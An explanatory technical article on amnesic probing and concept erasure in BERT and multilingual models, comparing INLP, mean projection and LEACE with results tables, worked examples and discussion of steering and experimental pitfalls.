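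Elazar and colleagues first removed label information from BERT's 768-dimensional last layer, so only the output layer used the edited states. The input included the words BERT had to predict, so it got 94% of them right before any removal.

| Label | Probe accuracy (%) | Directions removed | Words right after removal (%) | Words right after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
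| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing the directions that encode the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than 5. BERT's output layer therefore seems to depend on something in the part-of-speech directions. The result for grammatical relations is much weaker, because INLP left only 30 of the 768 directions and removing as many random directions lowered accuracy nearly as much.

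Probes could also detect phrase boundaries far better than chance, yet removing this information did not harm the model's performance. Elazar and colleagues conclude that high probe accuracy doesn't mean the model uses the information. They also report that probe accuracy and damage are uncorrelated across the six labels, with a rank correlation of about 0.09 in magnitude. But the correlation rises to 0.58 if we count only the damage beyond what random removal causes, and six labels are too few to distinguish either value from chance. The phrase boundary result is better evidence for their conclusion, at least for the last layer.

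BERT is trained to predict masked words, so Elazar and colleagues repeated the test with words masked. Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 33.3%, while random removal lowered it only to 54.6%. Accuracy fell most on function words, from 82% to 17% on determiners and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions. It fell only from 43% to 34% on nouns and from 47% to 35% on verbs. The tag narrows the options much more for a determiner than for a noun, because there are few determiners and thousands of nouns.

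The wrong predictions fit this explanation. In some sentences "and" became "rotate" and "a" became "final". Of 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, BERT replaced 200 with a noun or verb before the removal and 3,982 after it.

### Why INLP removes too much

Erasing a label with 12 values shouldn't require removing 264 directions. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) says INLP damages other information mainly because it uses so many projections. An invented example shows why INLP needs so many.

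Suppose hidden states have two coordinates. Half the words are nouns, whose states average (1, 1), and the states of the other words average (−1, −1). Within each group, both coordinates are normally distributed and independent, with a variance of 9 for the first and 1 for the second. The best linear probe relies mostly on the second coordinate because it is less noisy. The probe's weights are proportional to (1, 9), and it classifies 85% of words correctly.

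INLP projects out the direction (1, 9), which leaves only the direction (9, −1). The two groups' averages still differ along that direction, so a second probe is right 62% of the time. INLP then has to remove this direction too, which leaves nothing of the hidden state.

Mean projection instead removes the direction that connects the two averages. One projection is enough, because the averages then coincide. *LEACE* (2023) also makes the averages coincide but changes the hidden states less. If $\delta$ is the difference between the two averages, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the hidden states, the two methods are

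$$h'_{\text{mean}} = h - \delta\,\frac{\delta^\top (h-\mu)}{\delta^\top \delta}, \qquad h'_{\text{LEACE}} = h - \delta\,\frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta}$$

Mean projection and LEACE both subtract a multiple of $\delta$, but LEACE gives less weight to noisy directions when calculating how much to subtract. In the example, mean projection moves the state (5, 1) to (2, −2), while LEACE moves it to (3.6, −0.4). The average squared change is 7 for mean projection and 3.8 for LEACE. According to *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), no linear edit that removes the label, with or without an added constant, has a smaller average squared change than LEACE.

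If the researcher knows every word's true tag, a second version of *LEACE* can make the change even smaller. It subtracts the average for the word's tag and adds the overall average, so a noun at (5, 1) moves to (4, 0). The average squared change is 2.

Mean projection and ordinary LEACE preserve the same information. In the example, both keep only the difference between the two coordinates, so a newly trained linear probe would do equally well on either result. But they put the edited state in different places, which matters for amnesic probing because the rest of the model is frozen and can't adapt.

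With 12 tags, the averages differ along at most 11 directions, so both methods remove far fewer directions than INLP does.

### What equal averages guarantee

If every label has the same average hidden state, linear probes have zero V-information about the label. The reason is the same as in the XOR example. Let $\ell_y(s)$ be the log-loss when the correct label is $y$ and the probe's scores are $s = Wh + b$. This loss is a convex function of the scores, so for the words with label $y$,

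$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell_y(Wh+b) \mid y\right] \ge \ell_y(W\mu_y + b)$$

where $\mu_y$ is their average hidden state. If $\mu_y$ equals $\mu$ for every label, the right-hand side is the loss of a probe that gives every word the same scores. Such a probe can't have a lower average loss than the label entropy, so seeing the hidden state doesn't help.

The guarantee covers only linear probes. In the XOR example, the nouns and the other words both average (0.5, 0.5), so LEACE would leave the states unchanged and an MLP could still extract the full bit.

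Accuracy can also stay above chance after a successful removal, as it does for the linear probe in the XOR example. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that AUROC can likewise stay above 0.5 when the group averages are equal. Log-loss is therefore a better check of whether a linear removal has worked.

Other removal methods use different criteria. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes RLACE as a game in which one side picks a limited number of directions to remove and the other trains a linear probe to recover the label. SPLINCE has the same goal as LEACE, but also preserves the covariance between the hidden states and a task label. This is useful for removing an unwanted attribute from a working system. It seems less suitable for testing whether the model uses a feature, because it may prevent the performance loss the researcher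 wants to measure.

### What changed in 2025

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the experiment on BERT with all three methods. These are their results for words that BERT could see, which it predicted with 94.1% accuracy before any removal:

| Label | Method | Projections | Probe accuracy after removal (%) | Words right after removal (%) | Words right after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
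| Part of speech, 12 tags | INLP | 240 | 33.9 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
| | Mean projection | 12 | 24.1 | 86.9 | 94.1 |
| | LEACE | 12 | 25.9 | 90.2 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | INLP | 765 | 10.8 | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 16.7 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| | LEACE | 45 | 16.3 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Grammatical relation | INLP | 779 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| | Mean projection | 41 | 14.3 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| | LEACE | 41 | 14.3 | 86.8 | 93.7 |

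The results still support the conclusion that BERT uses part of speech, but the effect is much smaller. Removing the 12 tags lowers performance by 4 to 7 points, compared with 21 for INLP in the same study and 32 in the original. Most of the drop under INLP therefore came from removing information other than part of speech.

For the other two labels, random removal did more damage than INLP, so the INLP results are no evidence that BERT uses them. But this control was nearly meaningless, because in a space of 768 dimensions, removing 779 random directions leaves nothing and removing 765 leaves only three dimensions. INLP's own directions probably overlapped, which would explain why INLP left slightly more intact. Mean projection and LEACE remove so few directions that the random control lowers performance by less than half a point, which makes the comparison informative.

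Probes did about equally well after mean projection and after LEACE, as we would expect if both methods preserve the same information. BERT's word prediction accuracy was still 3 to 7 points higher after LEACE than after mean projection. That difference presumably comes from how far each method moves the hidden states, not from what information it leaves in them. Some of the damage that LEACE causes may therefore also come from moving the hidden states.

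As a further control, the researchers in both studies attached a vector identifying the correct label to each edited state and retrained the output layer. If restoring the label this way also restores accuracy, losing it can account for the damage. After mean projection or LEACE, accuracy recovered to almost 97% for all three labels. After INLP, it recovered to 97% for the 12 tags but only 87% for grammatical relations.

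This control is weaker than it looks because retraining itself raises accuracy. The recovered accuracy is higher than BERT's original 94%, and Elazar and colleagues found that retraining added 3 to 4 points even when they had removed nothing. For hidden words, the true tag is also a clue that BERT never had. Adding it raised accuracy to 66.5%, well above the original 57.0%, so the clue could make up for other information that INLP had destroyed. Retraining with shuffled labels would show how much of the recovery comes from the labels.

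Dobrzeniecka and colleagues also broke the results down by tag. Accuracy on determiners fell by 68 points after either mean projection or LEACE, while accuracy on nouns and verbs changed by at most about 5 points. The sample may have included only 34 determiners, judging by the percentages, but the pattern agrees with the original study.

### Pushing words towards another language

A more specific test than removing a feature is to change its value and see whether the output changes in the expected way. Srinivasan, Govindarajan and Mahowald (2023), in *Counterfactually Probing Language Identity in Multilingual Models*, did this for language identity in mBERT and XLM-R. They hid a word in an English sentence, pushed the last-layer hidden state at that position towards Spanish, and checked whether Spanish words became more likely.

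They first trained linear classifiers to tell the tokens of two languages apart, using four rounds of INLP. This splits each hidden state $h$ into one part $h_i$ along each classifier's direction and a remainder $h_N$. The edited state is

$$h' = h_N + 3\sum_i s_i h_i$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the classifier already places the state on the side of the target language and −1 if it doesn't. Every part therefore ends up on the target side, three times as far from the boundary as it was before.

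One experiment paired English with Spanish, Finnish, Hindi and Korean, using at least 205 sentences per language. Pushing the hidden states away from the sentence's language made words from the other language in the pair more likely in 98% of cases in mBERT and 92% in XLM-R. The original word became less likely in at least 98% of cases in both models, while the probability of words from a third language changed little. The results were similar whether or not the paired languages shared a script.

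The push didn't produce translations. If the hidden word was "cherry", its Spanish equivalent *cereza* was no more likely to gain probability than a random Spanish word such as *lápiz* ("pencil"). In one English sentence, a cat "came to a" hidden word, and mBERT's top predictions before the push included "friend", "house" and "dream". Afterwards they included *la*, *del* and *más*, common Spanish words that don't fit the sentence. Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that the push moves the model towards the general word frequencies of the target language.

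In a second experiment, Srinivasan and colleagues used factual statements as test sentences and trained the classifiers on text that mixed two languages. In XLM-R, the correct answer in the target language became more likely in 95% of cases and a random word in 86%, so there may be a small translation effect. These percentages don't show how much the probabilities rose. Srinivasan and colleagues also cite earlier work by Gonen and colleagues that did obtain translations from mBERT, by subtracting one language's average hidden state and adding another's. The result may therefore depend on the method used to change the hidden states.

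The experiment is good evidence that both models use language directions in the last layer to choose the language of a word. It doesn't test the middle layers, where probes can also identify the language.

In XLM-R, the language classifier fell to chance only after about 32 rounds of INLP, and by then the model's predictions were gibberish. With two languages, each round removes only one direction. Elazar and colleagues removed 240 random directions from BERT, and its accuracy at predicting hidden words fell by only about two points, so the number of directions probably doesn't explain the collapse. XLM-R may depend heavily on language identity, or the classifiers may have found directions that matter for other reasons. Removing 32 random directions from XLM-R would help test whether the number matters, but it wouldn't separate those two explanations.

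### Steering and outlier dimensions

Another way to change a feature is steering, which adds a fixed vector to the hidden states. The ACL 2026 version of *Model Internal Sleuthing* reports that steering works less well in the middle layers of models that strongly compress those layers, although probe accuracy there remains high. In a compressed layer, nearly all the variance lies in one or a few directions, so a feature can be easy to decode but hard to change.

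The preprint describes the experiment. For an inflection $i$, such as past tense or plural, the steering vector is

$$s_i = \mu_i - \lambda \cdot (\text{average of } \mu_j \text{ over the other inflections})$$

where each $\mu$ is an average hidden state and $\lambda$ ranges from 1 to 100. The researchers added these vectors to the hidden states of 1,000 test words and counted how often an MLP probe changed its prediction. In most models the prediction changed more than 95% of the time at every layer. In the Qwen2.5 models, the rate dropped to between 60% and 70% about a tenth of the way through the layers and then recovered.

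The score comes from a probe, so the experiment doesn't show whether steering changed the model's own output, as the preprint acknowledges. Compression can't fully explain the large drop, which the preprint singles out only in the Qwen2.5 models, because a single component also holds at least 90% of the middle-layer variance in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B.

High values of $\lambda$ also make the steering vectors less specific. Suppose one coordinate is 50 for every word, and another is 1 for past-tense verbs and −1 for all other words. With $\lambda = 1$, the vector for past tense is (0, 2), which changes only the tense coordinate. With $\lambda = 100$, it is (−4,950, 101), so nearly all of the change is in the coordinate unrelated to tense. A probe's prediction may then change simply because the edited state is so extreme.

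Outlier dimensions, which can cause this kind of compression, are a problem for any method that relies on averages. In the earlier French and Finnish example with 200 tokens per language, the averages differ by 4 on the language coordinate and, by chance, by about 2 on the irrelevant coordinate. A steering vector computed from these averages would point partly in a random direction.

Mean projection has the same weakness. Take a token that is 20 units from the average on the irrelevant coordinate and exactly average on the language coordinate. With the same estimates, mean projection moves the token's language coordinate by 8 units, twice the distance between the two languages. LEACE moves it by less than 0.03, because it gives noisy directions little weight.

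Dobrzeniecka and colleagues note that mean projection is sensitive to outliers, but they recommend trying it first because it takes less computation, and using LEACE if the controls give reason to doubt the result. They tested only BERT, where it takes about 450 components to explain 90% of the variance in the last layer. LEACE seems safer for a model whose layers concentrate their variance in far fewer components.

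### States that the model never produces

An intervention can make a model seem to use a feature that it ignores on real text. Suppose the language coordinate $l$ is 1 for French and −1 for Finnish, and a later layer computes

$$\max(0, l) + \max(0, -l)$$

The result is 1 for both languages, so the model's output never depends on which language it is reading. If a researcher deletes the feature by setting $l$ to 0, the result drops to 0 and the output may change. That change shows only that the model had never encountered a state with no language. Swapping 1 for −1 would correctly show that the output doesn't depend on the language, because the result would stay at 1.

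Swapping doesn't solve the problem if the edit is too large. When Srinivasan and colleagues pushed hidden states towards the language they were already in, the formula tripled the language component. If that had only strengthened the right language, the correct word should have become more likely or stayed equally likely. In XLM-R, it became less likely in 64% of cases. Larger pushes generally damaged the models more.

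Removing one feature can also remove others that correlate with it. In the earlier example of German nouns, deleting the noun direction may delete capitalisation as well. If the model then makes more mistakes, it may have been using the capital letters rather than the grammatical category. Random directions don't control for this, because they are no more related to capitalisation than to anything else. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could remove the noun information from words that all begin with a capital letter.

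### Backup copies and null results

A feature may survive an intervention because the model has another copy of it. When Elazar and colleagues used INLP to remove the 12 part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers could still largely recover the tags for visible words, with accuracy only 6 to 13 points lower than without the removal. After a removal in the second half of the network, accuracy was 17 to 46 points lower. INLP deletes only what linear classifiers can find, so the next layers can rebuild the tags from information in a nonlinear form, including the identity of the word.

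For hidden words, by contrast, probe accuracy after a removal at the second layer stayed between 33% and 42% in all later layers. Always guessing the most common tag would give 32%. Hiding the word may have left the model with less information for rebuilding the tag.

Language identity is probably harder to remove than part of speech, because every token in a sentence has the same language. If a researcher edits only one token, attention can restore the information from neighbouring tokens. Elazar and colleagues edited all the words but not BERT's special tokens, such as the one that marks the start of the text. In a test of language identity, those unedited tokens could still encode the language.

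The result also depends on the layer from which the feature is removed. Removing phrase boundaries from BERT's last layer did no harm. But when BERT predicted hidden words, removing the starts of phrases at layers 5 and 7, or the ends at layer 6, lowered its accuracy compared with random removal. BERT seems to use phrase boundaries in the middle layers and to have little need for them by the last one.

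If removing the feature has no apparent effect, the model may not use it, the edit may have missed a copy of it, or the effect may be too small to measure. Nonlinear probes on the edited layer and later layers can find some missed copies. If they do, the researcher can remove the feature again at each later layer, though each further edit risks more damage to other information.
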